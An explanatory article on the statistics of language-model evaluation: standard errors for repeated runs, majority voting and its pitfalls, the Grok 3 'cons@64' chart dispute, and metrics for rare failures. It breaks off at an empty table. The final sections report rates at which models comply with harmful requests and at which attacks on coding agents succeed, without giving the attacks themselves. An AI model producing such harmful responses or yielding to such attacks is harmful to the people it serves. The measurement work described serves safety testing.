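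Wang thinks this narrower target is appropriate only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or a set of important open problems that someone wants solved. Most evaluators use a benchmark to learn about an ability that extends beyond it, so they should report the larger standard error. Running the benchmark again will never reveal this error, because the questions are the same every time. A score can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still be a poor guide to performance on other questions.

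Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, treated the benchmark questions as fixed. They tested models on two sets of questions about compass directions, one with 100 questions and the other with 5,760, and ran each set up to 30 times in their main experiment. They calculated the range in which the average should fall if someone repeated the whole experiment. At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough to make this range no more than one percentage point wide. With 90 repeats, they could distinguish two services hosting the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 83.3% on one and 84.0% on the other, a difference of less than one question in 100. But as an estimate of accuracy on new questions about directions, a score of 84% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.7 points if the answers barely change between runs.

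Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 because it reduces the number of repeats needed. This works for a fixed benchmark, where the only noise is between runs, but lowering the temperature can also shift the score. On the larger set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55% at the default settings and 59% at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

They estimated the noise from the spread of whole-benchmark scores, which is unreliable with only a few runs. Wang recommends estimating the noise from scores on individual items. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate based on whole-benchmark scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate.

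### How much repetition helped on a coding benchmark

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site that checks solutions against hidden tests. Every model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for 15,840 runs in total. The temperature was 0.3, except for o4-mini, which doesn't accept a temperature setting. The medians below are for the detailed prompt and exclude o4-mini and one other model because their settings were inconsistent.

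They define a variance ceiling, which is the variance of a single-run score divided by the variance that would remain after unlimited runs:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} = 1+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

The median ceiling was 1.34, with models ranging from 1.05 (Qwen-Turbo) to 1.71 (Gemini 3 Flash). The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The 100-item example, with a ceiling of 1.33, is close to typical for this benchmark.

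The ceiling is low because the models were consistent. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, and repetition can't add much information about those. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling. For instance, the ceiling would be 3 if success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A higher temperature might also raise the ceiling. Zhou and colleagues found similar ceilings with both prompts but tested only one temperature, so their figures may not apply to evaluations at 0.7 or 1.

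#### The error of pooling runs

Answers to the same item share its difficulty, so five answers to each of 100 items don't amount to 500 independent answers. In the example, treating them as independent gives a pooled standard error of $\sqrt{0.20/500}$, or 2.0 points. This is half the correct value for new items and twice the correct value for the fixed benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found almost the same errors in real data, where pooled intervals were too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a median factor of 1.96 for the fixed set.

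| Calculation with five runs per item | Standard error in the example | Width of GPT-4.1's 95% interval on the coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| For new items | 4.0 points | 18.2 points |
| For the fixed benchmark | 1.0 points | 4.1 points |
| All runs pooled (correct for neither) | 2.0 points | 8.6 points |

The size of the first error depends on the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, which is the share of a single run's variance that comes from differences between items. For new items, a pooled interval from $R$ runs is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(R-1)\rho}$, which is 2 for five runs with $\rho = 0.75$.

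A clustered interval avoids the problem by treating all the runs on an item as one unit. The simplest method is to average each item's runs and compute the standard error from the $N$ averages. Another is the cluster bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws $N$ items at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each item drawn, recalculates the score, and takes the middle 95% of these scores as the interval. Engineers at the job site Indeed tested this in simulations in 2026. With 200 items and five runs, the interval contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time.

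They also tried redrawing the runs within each item. The resulting interval contained the true value 98.9% of the time, so it was wider than necessary. Zhou and colleagues used this method, but it did little harm in their case because noise between runs was a small part of the total. In their own simulations, it widened the intervals by less than 5%.

Items can also be related to each other. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points with questions grouped by passage and 0.44 with questions treated as independent. Repeating the runs doesn't reduce this added uncertainty, because the number of passages stays the same.

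#### What happens to the ranking

Sorting 16 models by score produces 15 pairs of neighbours. With clustered intervals, Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of these pairs at the 95% level, even after five runs per problem. The three pairs they could separate were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat Qwen-Plus by 5.5 points on a fixed set of 99 problems. The within-item variances of the two models give a standard error of about 1.6 points for that difference, so Flash-Lite is almost certainly better at these problems. The lead isn't large enough to establish that it would also be better at new ones.

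### Comparing two models on the same items

Wang found that averaging repeated runs often made comparisons between models much more sensitive, and in some cases made it possible to detect differences several times smaller. This is compatible with the variance ceiling, because the ceiling applies to one model's score, whereas Wang measured the difference between two models that had answered the same items.

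When a test happens to contain many hard items, both models score lower, and the difference between them changes much less. Formally, the between-item variance of the difference is

$$\sigma_{b,A}^2+\sigma_{b,B}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_A,q_B).$$

The covariance is large when the two models tend to do badly on the same items, and subtracting it removes the variance due to that shared difficulty. Noise between runs doesn't cancel this way because it is independent between the models, so their within-item variances add.

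Suppose both models have the variances from the earlier example. If they answered different sets of 100 items, the difference between their scores would have a between-item variance of 0.30 and a within-item variance of 0.10. If they answered the same items, and mostly the same ones were hard for both, the between-item variance might fall to 0.02, but the within-item variance would still be 0.10.

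| Standard error of the difference | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items | 6.3 points | 5.7 points | 5.5 points |
| Same items | 3.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

A 5-point lead on the same items is 1.4 standard errors with one run, which could easily be chance. With five runs it is 2.5 standard errors, which is probably not chance. The extra runs help this much because pairing scores by item removes most of the variance that averaging can't reduce, leaving mainly noise between runs.

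Wang's results for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, follow the same pattern. With one run and an unpaired comparison, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as variation between runs did.

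Averaging helps most when the two models being compared are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per issue, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive versions saved during training raised it to 3.5.

The LeetCode comparisons were paired too, so it is less obvious why so many neighbouring models could not be separated. A rough check is possible for one pair from the published figures. Gemini 3 Flash was 8.3 points ahead of QwQ-Plus and stayed ahead in 98.9% of the resampled tests, which implies a standard error of about 3.6 points. The between-item variance of the difference is then roughly 0.09, compared with 0.23 if how hard a problem was for one model had been unrelated to how hard it was for the other. The within-item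 variance is 0.12, so noise between runs was the larger part for this pair, as Wang would expect, and unlimited runs could narrow the interval by about a third. But models from different developers still fail on different problems, and with only 99 problems that alone leaves a standard error of about 3 points.

Temperature also contributes to the difference between the studies. Wang found that noise between runs tends to dominate paired comparisons at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, it dominated at 0.8, but differences between questions dominated at 0.2. The sum of the two was about the same at both temperatures. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, near the low end, where there is less noise between runs for averaging to remove.

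### Choosing the number of runs

NAAIMES advises evaluators to run several trials per item and to balance their number against the budget, but doesn't recommend a number. Zhou and colleagues derive one from costs. Suppose a new item costs $c_p$ to write and check, and each run costs $c_g$. A fixed budget then buys a number of items proportional to $1/(c_p+Rc_g)$, so the variance of the score is proportional to

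$$\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right)(c_p+Rc_g).$$

This is smallest when

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}.$$

If new items cost nothing beyond the run itself, one run per item is best. In the single-model example, five runs are optimal when a new item costs 75 times as much as a run. In the paired comparison, where the within-item variance is five times the between-item variance, five runs are optimal when a new item costs only five times as much as running both models once. The exact number of runs rarely matters much. On the LeetCode data, if problems were ten times as expensive as assumed, using five runs instead of the optimal 16 would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

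Pairing doesn't overturn the preference for more items when they are cheap. Ning and colleagues tested this directly by spending about 34 million tokens in each of three ways:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Using more questions gave the most precise comparison, with a standard error 33% lower than for five answers per search. The advantage is less certain in dollars than in tokens, because search fees and discounts for repeated text change the relative costs. The experiment didn't establish whether more questions or more answers gave better value for money. It covers one comparison with one family of models, but the variance formula also supports using more questions, because adding them reduces both of its terms.

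Often, though, an evaluator is using an established benchmark and can't add items. More runs are then the only way to gain precision without changing the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calculates the effect for a paired comparison on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, using plausible but invented variances. Increasing the number of runs per model from one to ten reduces the smallest difference that the comparison would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5.

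The evaluator needs both variances for these calculations, and a single run can't separate them, but a small pilot with repeated runs can. Zhou and colleagues suggest two or three runs, and Indeed suggests starting with three to five. The variance of the item averages includes $\sigma_w^2/R$, which the evaluator has to subtract to get the between-item variance. Wang found that skipping this correction with five runs on MATH500 produced errors of about 70% in the between-item variance of a paired difference.

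In Indeed's own data, the benefit of averaging runs varied widely between models. The engineers compared a step-by-step reasoning prompt with a direct-answer prompt on maths questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Averaging five runs reduced the confidence interval for the difference in scores to 46% of its single-run width for Qwen 3 8B, but only to 97% for Gemma 3 12B. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemma's score by 42 points and helped on much the same questions in every run, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of test questions.

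## What does a majority vote measure that an average does not?

Unlike an average, a majority vote measures the accuracy of a system that asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. This system can be more or less accurate than a single answer from the model. The size and direction of the difference vary between models, so voting can reverse their ranking.

### From one run to a majority

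Suppose an item has two possible answers and the model gets it right with probability $q$ on each run. The majority of three runs is correct if all three are correct, which has probability $q^3$, or if exactly two are. The second case has probability $3q^2(1-q)$, because the wrong run can come first, second or third. Together these make

$$3q^2-2q^3.$$

With $q = 0.6$, the majority is correct 64.8% of the time. Subtracting $q$ from the majority's accuracy gives the effect of voting, $q(1-q)(2q-1)$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The largest gain is 9.6 percentage points, at $q \approx 0.79$, and the largest loss is the same size, at $q \approx 0.21$.

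For any odd number of runs, $K = 2n+1$, the majority is correct if at least $n+1$ runs are:

$$P_n(q)=\sum_{k=n+1}^{2n+1}\binom{2n+1}{k}q^k(1-q)^{2n+1-k}$$

More runs push the result further in the same direction, towards 1 for items above one half and towards 0 for items below it:

| Success probability of one run | Three votes | Five votes | Eleven votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
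| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 100% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 0% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0% |

Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If jurors decide independently and each has the same probability of being right, a larger jury's majority verdict is more likely to be right when that probability is above one half, and more likely to be wrong when it is below.

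A model's runs are independent if, once the item is fixed, the result of one run does not affect the others. Fresh samples normally meet this condition. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, lists ways to break it, such as a server that reuses earlier work or a prompt that includes previous answers. On 128 maths problems, Liu simulated a cache that returned each of three responses three times. The first two calls always agreed, which implied that voting would change nothing, but the voted accuracy differed from that prediction by up to 0.78 points.

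Jurors in the theorem also have the same chance of being right in every case. A model's $q$ varies from item to item, so an average accuracy above one half doesn't guarantee that voting will help.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose that model A has $q = 0.9$ on 60 items and $q = 0.2$ on the other 40, while model B has $q = 0.6$ on all 100. Their expected scores are:

| Runs per vote | Model A | Model B |
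|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 60.4% | 75.3% |
| Unlimited | 60.0% | 100% |

Model A is better for someone who asks once, but model B is better for someone who asks three times and takes the majority answer. Voting helps B on every item because B answers each one correctly slightly more than half the time. A has little left to gain on its 60 easy items, and its wrong answers outvote its occasional correct ones on the 40 hard items.

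Model A's score also rises before it falls. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in real data and explained it by the mix of easy and hard items. Going from $K$ to $K+2$ runs changes an item's chance of success by an amount proportional to

$$[q(1-q)]^{(K+1)/2}\,(2q-1).$$

The effect of adding runs to the vote shrinks faster for items whose chance of a correct answer is further from one half. With three runs instead of one, model A gains 4.3 points on its easy items and loses 3.8 on its hard ones. With five instead of three, it gains only 1.2 points on the easy items, because they are already close to 100%, and loses 1.8 on the hard ones.

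With one kind of easy item and one kind of hard item, accuracy rises and then falls if the easy items are further from one half and common enough for the first step to be a gain. (The theorem in the paper states the condition on the share of easy items the wrong way round, as the formula above and model A both show.) If a share $\alpha$ of the items is easy, with success probability $p_1$, and the rest have success probability $p_2$, then the best number of votes is roughly

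$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

For model A this is 2.4, and the nearest odd number is three.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims that a model must label as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or lacking enough evidence. Accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls per vote from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, the model chose the correct label 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it chose the correct label 34% of the time and a particular wrong label 56% of the time, so a large enough vote almost always returns that wrong label. Different claims would be hard for a newer model, but accuracy can rise and then fall for any model if some items are easy for it and others are hard.

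### Predicting the effect from two runs

A single run per item can't show whether voting will help. A model could score 60% because it gets each item right 60% of the time, or because it always solves 60% of the items and never solves the rest. A majority vote over three runs would raise the first model's score to 64.8% and leave the second's at 60%.

Liu shows that two runs per item narrow the possibilities considerably. Let $\mu$ be the single-run accuracy and $\nu$ the share of items on which both runs are correct. Two independent runs are both correct with probability $q^2$, so $\nu$ estimates the average of $q^2$. The accuracy of three votes is the average of $3q^2-2q^3$, and the only unknown part is the average of $q^3$, which has a limited range once the other two averages are known. The accuracy of three votes must therefore lie between

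$$\nu+\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}\quad\text{and}\quad 3\nu-\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}.$$

These bounds are never more than 12.5 points apart. For model B, with $\mu = 0.6$ and $\nu = 0.36$, both are 64.8%. For model A, with $\mu = 0.62$ and $\nu = 0.502$, they are 57.5% and 69.3%. With enough items to measure $\mu$ and $\nu$ precisely, we could predict B's voted score exactly from two runs, but we couldn't tell which model wins with three votes, because B's score lies between A's bounds.

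If each item is run twice, a majority vote over three runs is certain to beat a single run when items with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as items with two wrong runs. Voting over three runs can't change the score by more than half the share of items on which two runs disagree. Two runs of Qwen2.5 7B at temperature 0.2 disagreed on 51 of 8,192 questions from QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Voting could therefore change its score by only about 0.3 points, or at most 0.46 after Liu allowed for sampling error and for having examined 18 settings.

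Liu also observed a reversal on the same QNLI questions. With one run, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 trailed Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.2 by 0.86 points, but it led by 0.37 points with three votes and by 1.04 with five. But the two models ran at very different temperatures. Phi scored about 83% on single runs at temperature 0.2 and about 80% at 2.0, and five votes at 2.0 raised its score only to about 82%. Voting recovered part of the accuracy lost at the high temperature, and an evaluator could have recovered all of it by lowering the temperature.

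The same caution applies to Liu's largest measured gain. With Phi at temperature 2.0 and a question wording that changed at random between calls, three votes raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2% on 1,024 questions, but a single run with one fixed wording scored 84.3% on the same questions.

### Several wrong answers, ties and invalid answers

The formulas so far assume that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer. That holds for a yes/no question, but a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so the wrong runs split their votes among them. Evaluators then usually take a plurality vote. Xuezhi Wang, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2022 called self-consistency, in which the model writes out several chains of reasoning and the most common final answer wins. With enough runs, the correct answer wins if it is more likely than any single wrong answer, even if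 $q$ is below one half.

On an item with $q = 0.4$, a majority vote over three runs is correct 35.2% of the time if all wrong runs agree with each other. If no two wrong runs agree, exactly one correct run produces a three-way tie, and breaking these ties at random adds $q(1-q)^2$, or 14.4 points, for a total of 49.6%. Compared with the 40% accuracy of a single run, voting lowers the score by about 5 points in the first case and raises it by about 10 in the second.

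The choice of voting rule also affects scores in practice. Liu ran Qwen3 14B nine times on each of 496 GSM8K problems. Single runs averaged 91.89%. Requiring more than half of the nine runs to be correct gave 92.74%. A plurality vote, which selects the most common answer, gave 93.25% when ties were broken randomly and 93.15% when the earliest tied answer won. The plurality vote's gain over the single-run average was about one and a half times that of the strict majority.

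Another drawback of voting over marks instead of answers is that it requires the answer key. An evaluator can check whether most of five programs passed the hidden tests, but a deployed system doesn't have those tests. It can vote only if it can reduce the responses to something comparable, such as a number or a label, which is hard for essays and chat.

#### Ties

An even number of runs can produce a tie. If ties are broken at random and there are two possible answers, the last run adds nothing. With two runs, for instance, the vote is correct with probability $q^2+q(1-q)$, which is just $q$. Liu proves that the same holds for every even number, so four votes are exactly as accurate as three. Other ways of handling ties give very different scores. These are the expected results for model B with four runs per item:

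| Treatment of two-two ties | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 47.5% |
| Break them at random | 64.8% |
| Leave the item unscored | 72.6% |

Inspect's majority vote uses the third rule, which drops about a third of model B's items. This raises the score because a random tie-break would have marked only half of those items correct.

#### Invalid answers

Majority voting also requires a rule for answers that the scorer can't read. Suppose five runs produce two correct answers, one wrong answer and two unreadable ones. If the evaluator discards the unreadable answers, the correct answer wins by two votes to one. If the evaluator counts them as votes against the correct answer, it has two votes out of five and no majority. If the evaluator treats "unreadable" as a separate answer, it ties with the correct one. The evaluator has to choose among the same three rules for refusals.

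Liu's scorer converted unreadable responses to "No" in one set of yes/no experiments. This could have marked unreadable responses correct whenever "No" was the right answer, but every response was readable. A vote needs a written rule for unreadable responses before the runs start, because an evaluator who sees the results first could pick the rule that favours a particular model.

### Error bars for a voted score

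Averaging five runs divides the noise from repeated sampling by five, but a vote of five still returns a single right or wrong result for each item. For $q = 0.6$, that result is correct 68.3% of the time, so its variance is 0.683 × 0.317, or 0.217. A single run has a variance of 0.24, which is hardly any higher. On the fixed set of 100 items, model B's standard errors are:

| Score | Standard error from run-to-run variance |
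|---|---|
| One run per item | 4.9 points |
| Average of five runs | 2.2 points |
| Majority of five runs | 4.7 points |

Using the average's standard error for the voted score would understate the uncertainty by more than half. On an item with $q = 0.9$, it would instead overstate the uncertainty, because the variance is 0.018 for an average of five runs and 0.008 for a vote of five.

Error bars for a voted score should come from repeating the whole procedure, including the tie-breaks and the handling of invalid answers. To measure directly how much a five-run vote varies, an evaluator needs several sets of five fresh runs. An evaluator can use fewer runs by recording more than one vote needs and averaging the vote's result over every subset of the right size. For example, if three of five runs are correct, seven of the ten groups of three have a correct majority, so the item scores 0.7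 for a three-run vote. The ten groups share runs, however, so they aren't ten independent votes.

To get an interval that covers new items, the evaluator can use the cluster bootstrap and recompute the votes in every resample. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,000 resamples of whole contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, a study of how well models read legal documents.

### Voting on contracts

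Zhang and colleagues used ContractNLI, a benchmark that asks whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They collected repeated answers from three language models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and from Jev, a system that answers structured questions about a contract. They compared the average accuracy of single answers with the accuracy of a majority vote of three, counting ties and invalid answers as wrong.

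On 30 contracts with one statement each, voting over identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, depending on the system. Voting over three differently arranged requests, for example with and without other statements shown, raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points. On another 93 contracts, voting over differently arranged requests raised Gemini's accuracy by 0.36 points and lowered the other three systems' by 0.63 to 1.02 points. All 12 confidence intervals for these changes included zero, and with so few contracts, a modest benefit or harm remains possible. A vote of three also costs three times as much as a single answer.

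The gains were small largely because the systems repeated their mistakes. Gemini gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests for each of the 30 contracts, so voting could not change its score. On the 93 further contracts, Jev gave the same wrong label all 12 times for 17 contracts, which accounted for 74% of its wrong or invalid responses. Claude Sonnet 5 did this for only six, which accounted for 42% of its errors. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Jev's 12 answers agreed more often than Claude's, but when they agreed they were right 80% of the time, compared with 92% for Claude.

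### Voting by judges

Voting has helped more when a model judges other models' output. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. They ran each judge three times and compared its verdicts with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

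| Judge | Single run (mean and standard deviation) | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

For DeepSeek and Qwen, the majority vote scored higher than the best of the three single runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are at most about one standard deviation between runs, so that conclusion is less secure than the one about voting.

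Voting could improve the judges because their verdicts often changed between runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, Llama's agreement with itself across runs was 0.33, DeepSeek's was 0.63 and Qwen's was 0.79. Llama was the least consistent but gained no more from voting than DeepSeek, probably because a judge with accuracy close to chance is usually wrong on many items, and voting makes it wrong on those items more often.

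A vote can also combine different models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) expected a majority of three cheap judges to be the safest way to decide whether olympiad proofs should pass. On 200 proofs, the majority agreed with human graders 85.5% of the time, while the best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 87.5% of the time at about a fifth of the cost. On all 1,000 proofs, agreement was 86.3% for the majority and 87.3% for the best single judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gaps are within the noise, but neither shows a benefit from voting.

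Condorcet assumed that voters make mistakes independently, but these three judges must often have made the same mistake on the same proof. Individually, they agreed with the human graders on 87.3%, 84.2% and 80.1% of the 1,000 proofs. If their mistakes had been independent, their majority vote would have agreed with the graders on about 93% of the proofs, nearly 7 points more than it did.

Grayzel found that the voting rule affected the kind of error more than the total number of errors. When a proof needed a pass from at least two of the three judges, 74% of the proofs that passed were good, and 91% of the good proofs passed. Requiring a pass from all three raised the first figure to 86% but lowered the second to 78%. The unanimous rule also varied least over four repeats on the 200 proofs, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, compared with more than 2 for the two least stable single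 judges.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, people argued publicly about a chart that mixed voted and single-run scores. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), which announced the company's new model, reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American maths competition for school students, and labelled the score "cons@64". According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, this stands for "consensus at 64", which means that the model attempts each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. The same report gives the single-run scores. An OpenAI employee pointed out that xAI was comparing its voted scores with a score of 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort.

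| Model | Single-run score on AIME 2025 | Consensus of 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not in the comparison |

OpenAI's model scored higher than both Grok models when all three were scored on single runs, but lower than both when only the Grok models were scored by majority vote over 64 answers. Voting also reversed the order of the two Grok models, although the 2.5-point gap between their voted scores is less than one question on the 30-question exam.

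LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* quotes Boris Power of OpenAI, who called Grok 3 a decent model but saw "no need to oversell" it. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", and posted a chart of results on the previous year's exam. OpenAI's releases had also included charts with shaded regions for extra computation. The practice was common, but a consensus of 64 is still not comparable with a single run. In *Grok Grok*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged xAI's chart unfair to the other models but did not call it a lie, because the voted part of each bar had its own shade of blue. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* objected that nobody could tell how much computation each score had required without exact details of what the shading meant.

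The criticism applies to only some of the results xAI reported. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that Grok 3 mini, without the extra computation, beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. But the text of xAI's announcement labels only the AIME 2025 result "cons@64", so readers can't tell from the text alone whether the other headline scores used voting.

### When a voted score is appropriate

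A voted score is the right one to report when the deployed system also votes, with the same number of runs and the same rule for ties. A company that sends each medical claim to a model five times and acts on the majority should test that procedure. So should an evaluator who uses the majority of three verdicts from a judge model, because the evaluator decides how the judge runs. In its announcement, by contrast, xAI told users to press a "Think" button and didn't say that this would start 64 runs. The 77.3% score was more relevant for someone who gets one response per question.

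Evaluators can also use voting to test what a model can do with more computation. Chen and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, whose leading score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, came from voting over 32 responses per question. It is fair to compare such a score with another model's if both models get the same number of runs and the same voting rule. A buyer may prefer to give both models the same budget instead, since 64 runs of a cheap model can cost less than one run of an expensive one.

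## What does a majority vote hide about safety and opinions?

A majority vote throws away the less common answers. On a maths test, those are often mistakes. In a safety evaluation, they may be the harmful responses the evaluator is looking for, and in a questionnaire on politics or values, they show how divided a model's answers are.

### Rare failures

Suppose a model responds harmfully to a request in 20% of runs. If an evaluator runs the request five times and keeps the majority label, that label is "harmful" only 5.8% of the time, although at least one of the five responses is harmful 67.2% of the time.

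Three other metrics keep the minority responses in view. Let success mean a safe response, so that $q_i$ is the chance that one run on item $i$ is safe. For $N$ items with $k$ runs each, the metrics are:

$$\text{Average failure rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i)$$

$$\text{Any-failure rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i^k)$$

$$\text{All-runs-pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i^k$$

The last two always add up to 100%. For the request above, with five runs, the metrics give:

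| Metric | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 20% | How often is a response harmful? |
| Any-failure rate | 67.2% | How likely is at least one harmful response in five? |
| All-runs-pass rate | 32.8% | How likely are five safe responses in a row? |
| Majority vote | 5.8% | How likely is it that most of the five are harmful? |

The choice of metric can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose one model responds harmfully in 20% of runs on every item, while another always responds harmfully on 10% of the items and never on the rest. The first produces twice as many harmful responses, but under a five-run majority vote its failure rate is 5.8%, compared with 10% for the second.

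The average failure rate is the right measure for predicting how many harmful responses a deployed model will produce. At a million requests a day, a failure probability of one in a million means about one harmful response a day. The any-failure rate suits cases where a single failure would be serious. It rises with the number of runs, $k$, towards 100% for any item that can fail, so it means little unless the evaluator states $k$.

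Benchmarks for AI agents use the same formulas to measure ability, calling the chance of at least one success pass@k and the chance of success in every run pass^k. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses pass@k to measure capability and pass^k to measure reliability. Over three runs, pass@k scores were two to three times as high as pass^k scores. An "at least one" rule is therefore lenient when the evaluator counts successes and strict when the evaluator counts failures. For graded answers, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) takes the lowest score among $k$ answers to each case and averages these scores over all cases.

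#### Estimating the rates

If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs on an item failed, the unbiased estimate of its any-failure rate over $k$ runs is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Like the earlier count of pairs from five runs, this is the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain a failure.

An item with no observed failures gets an estimated failure rate of zero and a standard error of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the true rate may still be above zero. Five safe responses out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 out of 100, the limit is still about 3%. Evaluations with few runs produce many items with no observed failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), shallow testing gave every model a strong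 safety score, and for several models a large majority of prompts had no observed failures.

How much the metrics differ depends on whether failures are spread across items or concentrated in the same ones. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran attacks on coding agents four times for each combination of task, model and agent software. The share of combinations with at least one successful attack was 46.0% after one run, 51.0% after two, 53.4% after three and 55.0% after four. If every combination had carried the same 46% risk in each run, the share would have been above 90% after four runs, so the failures must have clustered. The published figures imply that a majority vote over three runs would have given about 46%, almost exactly the average, but would have missed the combinations that failed only occasionally.

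Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared one greedy response with 10,000 sampled responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe under greedy decoding, each giving harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

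These large figures need care because an any-failure rate also accumulates the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of safe items at least once over 10,000 samples. The probability of harm on each request is more informative than whether any of so many runs failed, and Angell and colleagues also estimate that probability. Their method, importance sampling, draws responses from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common and then reweights them. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

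### How often a refusal changes

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Larsen sent 876 requests from two standard test sets to four open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

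| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
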